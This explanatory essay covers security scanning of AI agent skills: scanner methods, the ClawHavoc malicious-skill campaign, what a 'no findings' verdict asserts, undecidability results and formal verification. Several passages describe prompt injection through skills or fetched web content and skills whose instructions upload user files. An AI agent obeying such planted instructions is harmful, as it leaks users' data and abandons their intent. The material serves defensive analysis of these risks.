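# What "no findings" means in a security scan, and the case for defence in depth in AI agents

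## Background: what scanners inspect and what AI agents install

A security scanner is a program that inspects other software for flaws or signs that it is malicious, and reports what it finds. Since early 2026, scanners have also inspected the skills that people add to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading files, running commands or sending messages. A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. People get skills from registries, which are public sites much like app stores. They often install a skill without reading it, but they do see the result of a scan. On the registry skills.sh, for instance, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) gave a skill called vercel-security-access a "Pass" and a risk level of "SAFE", and also marked each of five threat categories SAFE. Someone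 about to install that skill may have little other information about whether it is safe.

### What a skill can do

The main file in the folder, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and the instructions (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*). The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents. When the description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full instructions into its context (the text the model is working from) and follows them. The instructions may direct the agent to read a document, run a bundled script or call another tool.

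Many skills contain no program. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills in *Context Matters*. On ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, 44.1% of skills included at least one script, compared with 12 to 16% elsewhere. Instructions in prose alone can still do harm. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address.

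A skill runs with the agent's full privileges, so the harm it can do depends on what the agent can reach. According to *Case Study* (2026), a guide to OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agent by default inherits the privileges of the user account that installed it. It can therefore open any file the user can open, unless the user turns on sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated area. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that a malicious skill can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an installed skill as part of the agent's "effective program", which seems right even when the skill is only a few paragraphs of English.

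Ordinary software packages also run with broad permissions, but Snyk's *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) stresses that skills differ from packages in who decides when to use them. A programmer who installs a package chooses which of its functions to call, whereas with a skill the agent makes that choice based on a written description.

Because the agent works from text, it is open to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. The instructions can be in the skill itself, or they can arrive later in content that is not in the skill's folder when a scanner reads it. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, a study from the security company Snyk, describe legitimate skills that fetch web pages or forum posts, where an attacker can plant instructions without changing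 the skill. They found that 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub exposed the agent to such outside content, as did 9% of the hundred most used on skills.sh.

### Kinds of scanner

The oldest method is signature matching. A signature is a fingerprint of a known malicious file or fragment, and the scanner compares each new file against a large collection of them. VirusTotal, a service that many registries and companies rely on, passes files to about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services and reports how many flag them. Signature matching is fast and works best on already catalogued malware.

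Static analysis examines code without running it. The simplest form searches for patterns, such as a command that reads stored passwords or a line that contains a secret key. More elaborate versions trace how data moves through a program or look for combinations of behaviours. For example, many legitimate programs read a secret or send data over the network, so a rule may flag only programs that do both.

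A scanner can also run the program in a sandbox and watch which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Koc and colleagues note that this kind of test is generally needed to confirm what a skill does in use. None of the three scanner families they compared on ClawHub fully observes this behaviour.

Dependency checking is narrower. Most software relies on libraries that other people wrote. A dependency scanner lists these libraries and their versions, then looks each one up in a database of known flaws, so it won't find a new mistake in the program's own code.

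The newest method is review by a language model, which reads the whole folder and describes what its contents would do. VirusTotal's version, Code Insight, starts with SKILL.md and then reads any scripts it refers to. It looks for outside downloads, access to sensitive data, network activity, and instructions that could push the agent into unsafe behaviour. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill that no antivirus engine flagged but Code Insight identified as malicious. One case chosen by the tool's maker can't establish how often the tool succeeds, but it shows why a registry full of written instructions would benefit from a scanner that can interpret them.

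Products often combine methods. Replit (2026), a coding platform, runs a dependency scan and static analysis on a user's project, then uses a language model to assess which findings an attacker could exploit. Snyk's scanner for skills pairs several language-model judges with fixed rules.

### From files to a verdict

A scan first produces findings, which are suspected flaws or signs of malice that the scanner reports, usually with a severity grade. In the scheme that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use, prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads are critical, and careless handling of passwords and access keys is high. Fetching third-party content and having direct access to the user's money are both medium.

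Some rule must then turn the findings into a verdict, the overall decision such as "clean" or "do not install". Yang and colleagues examined the source code of the four openly published scanners that registries use and found that the rules vary a good deal. Cisco's skill-scanner blocks a skill if any finding is graded high or critical. NVIDIA's SkillSpector adds up severity scores, multiplies the sum if the skill contains executable scripts, and compares the result with a threshold. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard starts from 100 and subtracts a penalty for each finding. It produces a score but no verdict, so Yang and colleagues had to choose a cut-off. They chose 60, and one high finding or two medium ones can lower a skill's score to that level.

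A scan's result depends on grading as well as detection. On 16 and 17 February 2026, three companies scanned the same skill on skills.sh, a guide that tells agents how to open protected preview sites hosted by Vercel. Snyk (2026) failed it, with a high-severity finding because users give the agent a secret key and a medium-severity one because the agent then reads web pages of unknown content. Socket (2026) gave a warning with one medium alert and said the skill was "not malicious in itself". Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) noticed much the same things as Snyk but passed the skill, grading the web pages as low severity and treating the handling of the key as standard practice.

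Gen passed this skill with a low-grade finding and vercel-security-access with none. Both scans count as clean, since the term usually covers scans with no findings as well as scans with no findings serious enough to block. The summary on a registry page can hide this difference. It can also hide disagreement between methods. For example, ClawHub's audit page for one skill shows that all 63 antivirus vendors reported it clean, while SkillSpector reported three medium findings.

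### Honest mistakes and hostile intent

A malicious skill is designed to do harm, while a vulnerable skill contains an honest mistake that could cause damage by accident or give an attacker an opening. OpenClaw's example of a malicious skill claims to summarise the user's logs but sends them off the machine. Its example of a vulnerable skill is well-meaning but points the agent at a command that wipes a live system if one option is wrong. Although the author's intent may matter little to the owner of the wiped system, a registry has to consider it because it would ask the author of a vulnerable skill for a correction and ban the author of a malicious one.

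Scanners are bad at distinguishing malicious skills from careless ones, partly because both can behave the same way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say they use their high and medium grades to mark exposure to risk, not to judge intent. Unit 42 compared skills' declared behaviour with their actual behaviour and found that most didn't match, in the vast majority of cases because of sloppy documentation.

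Human reviewers disagree as well. Yang and colleagues called a skill malicious if its author meant to compromise the user, risky if the intent was legitimate but the behaviour could do damage, suspicious if they could not tell, and benign otherwise. When they applied these definitions to 157 skills that earlier researchers had published as confirmed malicious, they upheld the label for 95. Any count of malicious skills, including those below, depends on the definition used and who applied it.

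### Misses and false alarms

A scanner can be wrong in two ways: it can flag a harmless skill or miss a malicious one. As a made-up example, suppose a registry holds 1,000 skills, 50 of them malicious, and a scanner flags 135.

| | Scanner flags it | Scanner passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The 10 malicious skills that pass are false negatives, or misses. The 95 harmless skills that the scanner flags are false positives, or false alarms. Recall is the share of malicious items that the scanner catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the scanner flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%.

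Recall uses only the top row and the false-positive rate only the row beneath it, so neither means much alone. A scanner could achieve perfect recall by flagging everything, or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging nothing. For real scanners, moving the threshold for blocking usually improves one rate and worsens the other.

Nobody can fill in this table for an entire real registry, because nobody knows how many of its skills are malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues treat scanner results as alerts for this reason. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one critical issue in 534 of 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 skills as malicious by hand, but they didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. The gap between 534 and 76 therefore includes both false alarms and attacks that no person had yet checked.

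### ClawHavoc and the start of registry scanning

Registries began scanning in earnest after an attack. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and spread quickly, and ClawHub filled with skills uploaded by strangers. According to OpenSourceMalware, attackers published 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January 2026. By 1 February, the security company Koi (2026) had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and counted 341 as malicious. It attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills were disguised as everyday tools such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that their purpose was to infect Apple computers with Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

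A few accounts can produce numbers like these. VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to one ClawHub user. Koi had counted 824 by 16 February, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published on 5 February, anyone could still install 8 of their 76 confirmed cases from ClawHub.

OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal on 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. The Decoder describes it as a response to the attack. OpenClaw says that ClawHub packs each new skill into an archive and computes a hash, a short string that identifies those exact files. If VirusTotal already has a Code Insight verdict for that hash, ClawHub uses it. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive for analysis. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, adds a warning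 to suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day in case the verdict changes. OpenClaw also told users in the announcement that "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

skills.sh followed within days. Vercel had launched it only on 20 January, and on 17 February Snyk announced that it was scanning skills for the site. Gen and Socket joined as auditors, and Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* puts the coverage at more than 60,000 skills. The response to a bad verdict is milder than ClawHub's. The site hides a malicious skill from its search results and leaderboard, and shows a warning to anyone who reaches the page directly. One likely reason is that skills.sh only indexes folders that sit in other people's repositories, whereas ClawHub hosts the files itself.

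On 9 March, ClawHub had 18,412 skills and skills.sh had 86,800, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. They report that the registries' own scans flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on a third registry, SkillsDirectory. Differences that large suggest that the scanners used different standards, and Holzbauer and colleagues suspected many false alarms.

By June, ClawHub had changed its procedure. Static analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector now each examine a new skill. A language-model reviewer called ClawScan then assesses their output together with the skill's origin and history, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. In the snapshot of 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May, ClawScan had labelled 206 malicious, 25,504 suspicious and the remaining 41,743, about 62%, clean. OpenClaw has since added Tencent's scanner to the process.

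Some registries still do without. Yang and colleagues found no scanner at skills.rest, and none at SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files.

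## What the words "no findings" assert

Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, the documentation for its open-source scanner, includes the output of a sample run. The scan takes 0.15 seconds and ends with the status "OK", the words "No findings" and a total of zero. Cisco notes underneath that this does not guarantee that the skill is free of all risk.

Cisco gives the reasons in a longer notice headed "Scope and Limitations". "No findings" means that the scanner detected no known threat patterns, not that the skill is secure, benign or free of vulnerabilities. The tool "does not certify security". Its coverage is incomplete, and no configuration eliminates every false alarm and every miss. Cisco calls scanning one component of defence in depth (using several different kinds of control) and recommends that people also review the code in high-risk deployments.

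The notice is frank, but readers need to look at the scanner's options to see how limited a claim "no findings" is. It means only that a specific version of specific rules, applied on a specific date to the files the scanner read, produced nothing at or above a specific threshold. Leaving out any of those qualifiers changes the meaning.

### The qualifiers

By default, Cisco's scanner matches patterns in all files, checks compiled Python files and traces data through chains of shell commands. Another analyser uses a language model to work out what the instructions mean, but it is optional and the user has to supply an access key for a model. Yang and colleagues describe a spreadsheet skill whose last written step sends the user's file to an outside address. The default run would catch it only if the wording matched a pattern. A run that includes the language model can also end in "no findings",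 so someone who forgets the words "these rules" will treat the two runs as the same test.

Rules can also remove findings. According to Cisco's *FAQ*, users can add a second language-model pass that discards likely false alarms, or a consensus mode that runs the model several times and keeps only what most runs agree on. With three runs, a threat that only one run detects is dropped. Both options are reasonable, because people stop reading the results of scanners that flag everything. But "no findings" may then mean that the scanner flagged something and then discarded it. ClawHub's public audit pages also omit low-confidence findings, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*.

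Each analyser covers only some of the files. The one that traces data through programs handles only Python, and the language model gets SKILL.md and the scripts. Cisco's scanner can look up binary files (compiled files that a person can't read as text) in VirusTotal's database, but only if the user turns that option on. Executable and opaque binaries lower a separate "analyzability score", but a user who reads only "no findings" will miss this hint that the scanner could not analyse everything.

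Version and date matter because the rules keep changing, and a scan can't use a signature written after it ran. VirusTotal therefore stores each engine's version and the date of its last signature update with the result. In VirusTotal's report on one file from February 2025, the update dates run from 3 December 2024 to 13 February 2025, so the engines were not equally current. ClawHub rescans skills daily for the same reason, and the verdict on a skill can change from clean to malicious overnight even if the skill itself hasn't changed. A clean result also goes out of date when an author publishes a new version, because it no longer describes what users will install.

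The threshold for a good result also varies. When called from code, Cisco's scanner returns a value named is_safe, which is true whenever the scan produced no high or critical findings. ClawHub awards a "Pass" when its audit shows no issue above low risk. A medium finding would therefore leave is_safe true but prevent a Pass, at least if the finding is visible. OpenClaw's *API and trust* defines "clean" more loosely still, requiring only that the checks found nothing that blocks the release.

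### The empty scanner

A scanner that opens no files would print "no findings" for every folder, and the statement would always be true, because a program that reads nothing finds nothing. It would also never raise a false alarm. On the made-up registry of 1,000 skills, 50 of them malicious, it would be right about 950, or 95%. That makes it more accurate than the scanner in that example, which caught 40 of the 50 malicious skills but flagged 95 harmless ones, and so was right about only 895.

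Cisco's explanation of "no findings", that the scanner detected no known threat patterns, would also be true of the empty scanner. Cisco's tool does a great deal more than the empty scanner, but the same explanation fits both, so even an honest caveat can't show how good a scanner is. To judge that, a reader needs the scanner's recall, which is zero for the empty scanner.

A clean result is evidence that a skill is harmless only if malicious skills get clean results less often than harmless ones do. The strength of that evidence depends on both rates, so recall alone isn't enough to judge it. A scanner that flags skills by tossing a coin has a recall of 50%, but it also flags half of the harmless skills, so a clean result from it isn't evidence that a skill is harmless.

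ClawHub's audit page comes close to the empty scanner. It displays "No VirusTotal findings" when the registry has no vendor counts from VirusTotal to summarise. ClawHub may have received no results at all, but most people would take the message to mean that dozens of antivirus engines had examined the skill and found nothing.

### How VirusTotal words an empty result

VirusTotal's own labels are more precise. A result of "harmless" means that the engine classifies the file as not malicious, while "undetected" means that the engine "has no opinion about this file". Separate labels cover engines that ran out of time, failed or don't support the file type. Google Threat Intelligence, a related Google service, uses the same scheme in its *File Analyses* documentation. For web addresses, VirusTotal's *Reports* likewise separates a "clean site" from an "unrated site", which the engine's maker has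 never reviewed.

ClawHub loses some of this care when it turns the engine counts into sentences for users, such as "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean." VirusTotal's guide to reports does not list "clean" among the results for files. The nearest is "undetected", so the 62 engines probably returned that. "Sixty-two vendors expressed no opinion" would be closer to VirusTotal's definition, and less reassuring. VirusTotal warns users in *False Positive Contacts*, a help page for people disputing a result, that "0/60 doesn't always mean good".

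### Five stronger claims

People who read "no findings" often hear one of five other claims, all of which need more evidence than the scan supplies.

| Claim | What it adds | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis completed | The scanner read everything it was supposed to read | A record of the files it read, skipped or failed on |
| No known vulnerabilities | Nobody has recorded a flaw in this software | A full list of components and a current database of flaws |
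| No vulnerabilities | The software has no flaws, including ones that nobody has discovered | A proof that covers every kind of flaw |
| Not malicious | The author means no harm | Evidence about the author and the purpose, as well as the files |
| Safe to use here | The risk is acceptable for this agent, with its accounts and data | Knowledge of the agent's permissions and surroundings |

The claims get stronger further down the table, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. Software without vulnerabilities has no known ones, but it can still be malicious, since a competently written password thief may contain no mistakes. An honest skill may contain many. A skill with a serious flaw can be safe to use in some settings, such as a sandbox with no network connection and nothing worth stealing.

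Suppose a skill's folder contains a file that the scanner can't parse, meaning it can't turn the file into something its rules can examine. If nothing else in the folder triggers a rule, "no findings" is true, but "analysis completed" is false, and the scan doesn't support the other four claims for that file. Such failures are ordinary. In the February 2025 report, VirusTotal lists two engines that failed and eleven that didn't support the file type. None of those thirteen examined the file, so it would be wrong to count them as "clean".

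Cisco's is_safe is a weaker claim than "no findings", because it remains true when all the findings are below high severity. For example, it is true for a skill whose scan produced two low-severity findings and a medium one. A programmer may read the name as "safe to use here". Cisco's documentation includes a comment next to the sample code to prevent this, but the comment only helps people who read the documentation. A name such as no_high_findings would be clumsier but hard to misunderstand.

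A skill that isn't malicious but needs dangerous access poses a different problem. ClawHub's *Cisco Firewall Audit* is the audit page for a skill that guides an agent through a review of a company's firewalls. The skill installs no code and changes no settings, and the page shows that 65 of 65 vendors "flagged this skill as clean". ClawHub also advises users to get explicit authorisation, to prefer a read-only account, and to treat the collected configurations and logs as sensitive. The advice is sound, because a firewall's configuration contains a lot of information that would help an intruder. If the same agent also reads email from strangers, a prompt injection could make it leak that information. A company might sensibly accept the skill on an isolated machine and refuse it on the agent that handles its email. A scan of the skill's folder can't distinguish between these cases, because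 the folder is identical in both.

OpenClaw gives a skill both an audit status and a risk level. The status indicates how users should respond to the audit result, and the risk level describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts on the user's behalf may get a status of "Review" and a risk level of "Medium" even if the audit found nothing wrong with its purpose.

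### "Known exploitable vulnerabilities" in EU law

Legislators have also had to choose among these claims. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that companies supply in the EU. Where a risk assessment shows that the requirement applies, products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions.

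The European Commission states in its FAQ on the Act that manufacturers do not have to ensure that a product is free from all vulnerabilities. Its example is a smartphone whose password check an attacker could skip, but only by taking the phone apart and using something like a laser on it. The manufacturer may conclude that this flaw isn't exploitable in practice. The requirement also applies only when the manufacturer places the product on the market. A flaw discovered while a laptop is on a shop's shelf does not breach it, although the Act has separate rules on fixing vulnerabilities.

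This requirement is not yet in force. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, and products already on the market by then are exempt from the main requirements unless substantially modified. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026 and also covers those older products. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* confirms this, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the same two starting dates in its account of the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026. Many skills will probably fall outside the Act, because it covers commercial supply and generally excludes open-source software that its makers don't monetise.

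The wording resembles a careful reading of a clean scan, because it covers only flaws that are known at a certain date and exceed a certain level of practical danger. But a clean scan does not establish even the absence of such flaws, since a flaw may be recorded in a database that the scanner does not consult. Cisco's list of analysers, for example, includes no check of a skill's libraries against databases of known flaws.

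### A third verdict

If a scanner can report only findings or "no findings", it will report "no findings" for a file it failed to read. The obvious remedy is a third verdict, "not analysed". VirusTotal already has an equivalent for single engines. ClawHub has one for whole audits, which it marks "Pending" if they haven't finished and "Error" if it could not complete them. Partial failures are harder to show, and some scanners report success after analysing only part of what they received.

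The main objection is that users want a yes or a no. They have to install the skill or leave it, and they can't tell which to do from "not analysed". More categories also give people more to misread. An independent analyst wrote in a talk abstract for the Virus Bulletin security conference (2017) that most VirusTotal users outside the anti-malware industry quickly draw wrong conclusions from its results. VirusTotal's distinctions were evidently not enough to prevent this.

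The objection is right about what users need to see, but a scanner can record three outcomes even if the registry shows users two. The registry can then refuse any skill the scanner couldn't fully read. ClawHub did so in 2026 when one of its scanners, made by Tencent, could not inspect a certain type of compiled file. OpenClaw says ClawHub rejects any skill that contains such files until Tencent releases a fix. Users don't have to interpret anything, but honest authors must remove the files or wait.

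Refusing every skill that contains an unread file would not work, because almost any scan leaves something out. If an unread font or logo were enough to make a skill "not analysed", the label would soon be so common that nobody paid attention to it. A workable rule would probably block a skill when the agent could run the unread part or take instructions from it. Leaving such a skill available with a mild warning would give attackers a reason to make malicious skills unreadable.

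## Why no scanner can detect everything

A scanner that reads every file in a skill can still misjudge it. Many misses come from weak rules or old signatures, and better engineering would prevent those. But some misses will always remain possible, because no program can correctly classify every other program as harmful or harmless. The proof is short, but people often conclude more from it than it shows.

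### The program that does the opposite

Fred Cohen began the formal study of computer viruses in the 1980s. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) proved that no detector can recognise every virus from its code without also mistaking some other programs for viruses.

Suppose someone has built a perfect detector, D, which always finishes and correctly labels any program "virus" or "not a virus". Program C contains a copy of D and runs it on C's own code. If D returns "virus", C stops without touching anything, so D has flagged a program that infects nothing. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another file, so D has cleared a program that does infect. D is wrong about C either way, so it was not perfect.

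The computer scientist David Evans reaches the same conclusion from an older result. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans takes any program, redirects its file operations to a throwaway copy of the disk so that it can't infect anything, and adds a final step that infects a real file. The modified program acts as a virus only if the original part finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any given program will stop, which Turing proved impossible.

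The same argument works if the program's last step uploads the user's passwords instead of spreading an infection. Henry Gordon Rice had already published a proof of the general version, now known as Rice's theorem, in 1953. If some programs behave in a given way when they run and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. The theorem doesn't cover how code is written, so any search tool can check whether a script contains the word "password". But no tool can correctly decide for every script whether it will ever send a password to a stranger.

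### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that is right about every program, but not one that is right about almost every program people actually write. For example, it is still easy to see that a three-line script that prints the date is not a virus. Cohen pointed out that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, but a suitable virus can evade any particular detector. Spinellis mentions a stronger result by later researchers, that some types of virus escape every detector that makes no errors.

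The proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory, which no real machine has. On a real machine, a detector could in principle run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which the program would repeat itself forever. Evans accepts this but shows that this method is useless in practice, because a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

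A more useful way out is to accept false alarms but not missed threats. A detector can clear only the programs it can prove harmless and reject all others, including some harmless ones. This is compatible with Rice's theorem because the detector still misclassifies some programs.

### Sound analysis and its price

An analysis is sound if, within its stated assumptions, it never misses a defect of the kind it covers. It achieves this by overestimating what a program can do. For example, a script might upload a file only if a long calculation gives an even number. A sound analyser that can't determine whether the result is even or odd allows for both, and reports the upload. If the result is always odd, the report is a false alarm. But the analysis covers everything the script could do, plus some things it couldn't, so it doesn't miss a real upload.

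Sound analysers work well in some fields. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of Astrée, which proved that flight software for the Airbus A380 was free of runtime errors. Aircraft makers can investigate every alarm and tell their programmers to avoid constructions that the analyser handles badly.

A commercial scanner has to accept code from strangers, who can write it however they like. Ordinary programs load extra code while running or build commands from pieces of text, and a sound tool that can't resolve these has to treat them as malicious. On a skill registry, such a tool would probably flag a large share of the useful skills. Evans says that vendors instead balance false alarms, which annoy customers, against missed viruses. Cohen suggested a similar compromise in 1984. Vendors presumably have an incentive to accept more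 misses, because customers see every false alarm but seldom learn about a miss.

Academic tools rarely come with a proof of soundness either. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) surveyed 246 static security analysers from the research literature. Only 19 of the papers included formal proofs of any kind, 8 of those proved soundness, and 147 papers did not discuss any limitations. The survey defines soundness as having neither false positives nor false negatives, which is much stricter than the usual meaning, so when a scanner is described as "sound", it is worth checking which definition its makers used.

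### Dijkstra's remark about testing

Discussions of scanning often cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He had just calculated how long it would take to test a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers on every possible input. There are 2^54 pairs of numbers, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

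A modern chip that performed a billion multiplications a second would finish Dijkstra's test in about seven months. But processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, and the same chip would need about 10^22 years to try every pair of those.

The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that Dijkstra's remark isn't literally true. Testing a function on every possible input does show that it has no bugs, if the set of inputs is small and finite. Dijkstra was also writing about mechanisms treated as black boxes, and his remedy was to look inside them. His point applies most directly to scanners that run a skill in a sandbox, because a run shows only what the skill did with those inputs on that occasion. Static analysis avoids this problem by looking inside the skill, but it is still limited by Rice's theorem.

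### Proof in place of scanning

A mathematical proof can show that software has no bugs of a specified kind, and developers have done this for some real software. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires and that it has certain security properties. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), this took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C code.

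The seL4 proof doesn't contradict Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a single automatic method that works for every program, whereas the seL4 team needed a proof for only one program, which they had written themselves. Finding such a proof can take years, but a computer can check a finished one step by step. A registry could in principle reject any skill submitted without a proof, but honest authors would then have to do the difficult work of finding one.

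Until recently, the work required was enough to make this unrealistic. In February 2026, de Moura, who created Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI agents had built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks but that AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct. By November, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) described how coding agents working in parallel had ported CompCert, an existing verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. Porting a compiler that already has a proof is easier than proving a new one correct, but it is still a large job to finish in that time.

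Google DeepMind went further that month with Signal, whose encryption protocol WhatsApp also uses. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that AI agents took four weeks, and more than six million lines of Lean, to prove that Signal's core cryptographic code has the security properties its experts specified. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. The task would once have taken an expert team years, so the work required is now a much weaker objection to verification than it was at the start of 2026.

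A proof still covers only the statement that someone chose to prove. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) states that a successful check in Lean establishes correctness relative to the statement and whatever the proof depends on. For Signal, humans worked with AI models to write the specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* adds that the proof concerns the compiled program and relies on a formal model of the processor's instructions and of Linux processes. If the model of the processor is wrong, the conclusion may not hold on a real phone. The work also covered only parts of the protocol and left out most of the app, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

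Lean (2026), a set of slides from the language's developers, describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved it correct. The theorem shown there is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, provided the data is no larger than a set output limit. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so it doesn't by itself show that the library compresses anything. The converted library also passed zlib's test suite, which is separate evidence that it works.

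kirancodes, in *who watches the watchers*, then set Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to look for bugs in the verified library. Overnight it made 105,823,818 automated test runs. The search turned up two bugs, both outside the verified code, according to Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*. The proof held up very well where it applied. A user who heard only that the library was "verified" might not have known where that was.

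The program people run can also differ from the one that was verified. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that translates Rust programs into Lean and proves facts about the translation. Its developers test whether the translation behaves like the original, but they don't prove that it does.

The specification is the hardest part to automate. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first define how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated AI workflow that writes both specifications and proofs. It produced over 1,200 checked theorems across three real codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot. But a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong property, and *VeriBench* (2026) reports bugs even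 in specifications written for benchmarks.

Most people can agree on what a compression library should do, but nobody has written a comparable specification for "this skill is not malicious".

### SkillFortify's guarantee

Bhardwaj's SkillFortify is an attempt to bring formal guarantees to skills anyway. Instead of trying to define malice, it asks whether a skill can use more access than it declares. It considers eight resources, including files, the network and the command line, and gives each an access level of none, read, write or admin. A web address in the skill implies at least read access to the network, for example, and a command implies write access to the command line. SkillFortify then compares the inferred level with the declared one for each resource *r*:

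inferred(*r*) ≤ declared(*r*)

If this fails for any resource, the tool reports a violation. Bhardwaj's theorem is that if there are no violations, no run of the skill exceeds its declared access.

This is a more definite claim than "no known threat patterns", but it depends on the tool having found everything the skill does. SkillFortify analyses only the operations it can extract from the files, so it may miss a command that a script assembles while running. Bhardwaj describes such a case as "outside the theorem, not a counterexample to it". That is logically fair, but it means the guarantee doesn't cover some of the programs for which it would be most useful. A stricter tool would treat such a script as needing full access and report a violation, but it would also raise more false alarms.

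A skill can also do harm using only the access it declares. A spreadsheet skill that uploads the user's file to a stranger would be consistent with the theorem if it declared that it reads files and sends data over the network.

Bhardwaj also tested how well SkillFortify detects malicious skills, using a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless ones. It caught 250 of the malicious skills, or 92.6%, and raised no false alarms. Pattern matching alone caught all 250. A further check, which looks for encoded data combined with outside network access, fired 44 times, but only on skills the patterns had already caught. The 92.6% therefore measures how well a list of patterns works, and is very little evidence of the theorem's value.

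The measurement probably also overstates the scanner's accuracy. Bhardwaj drew both the detection patterns and the benchmark's attack types from the same sources, including the ClawHavoc campaign and MalTool, a research collection of malicious tools. A program generated the test skills, including the harmless ones. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real harmless skills, which often run commands and use the network, would be a harder test.

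Of the 20 misses, 12 involved deceptive names. SkillFortify missed all 8 skills that took the name of a company's internal skill, and 4 of the 8 whose names resembled those of popular skills. No analysis of a folder alone can reliably catch these, because the deception depends on how a skill's name relates to other names. Bhardwaj says that SkillFortify is not sound as a malware detector. The guarantee also doesn't cover what a language model does in response to a skill's written instructions.

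### Instructions without a fixed meaning

Rice's theorem is about programs, whose code determines what they do with a given input, but models can interpret a skill's prose in different ways. Given the instruction "delete any files the user no longer needs", one model might ask the user first, while another might empty a folder of old photographs. Bhardwaj notes that the same text can also lead to different behaviour with a new version of the model or different settings for the randomness in its output.

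In principle, one could get round this by fixing the model, its random choices and all its inputs, so that an agent following a skill becomes an ordinary computer program. But a result about that program would apply only to that combination, and could stop being true when the user updated the model or opened a different email. A scanner that uses a language model to review skills is in effect predicting how another model will read them, and even a prediction that may be good doesn't prove what the other model will do.

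This problem is common because many skills consist only of prose. A sound analyser would have to assume that an agent might do anything the prose could lead it to do, so it would reject nearly every skill.

Even a perfect prediction of a skill's behaviour would not show whether that behaviour is harmful. Suppose a skill instructs the agent to send the finished accounts to a certain address. This is the skill's purpose if the address belongs to the user's accountant but theft if it belongs to a stranger, and the folder may contain nothing that shows whose address it is. Similarly, deleting old logs is routine on a test machine but could destroy evidence at a company under investigation.

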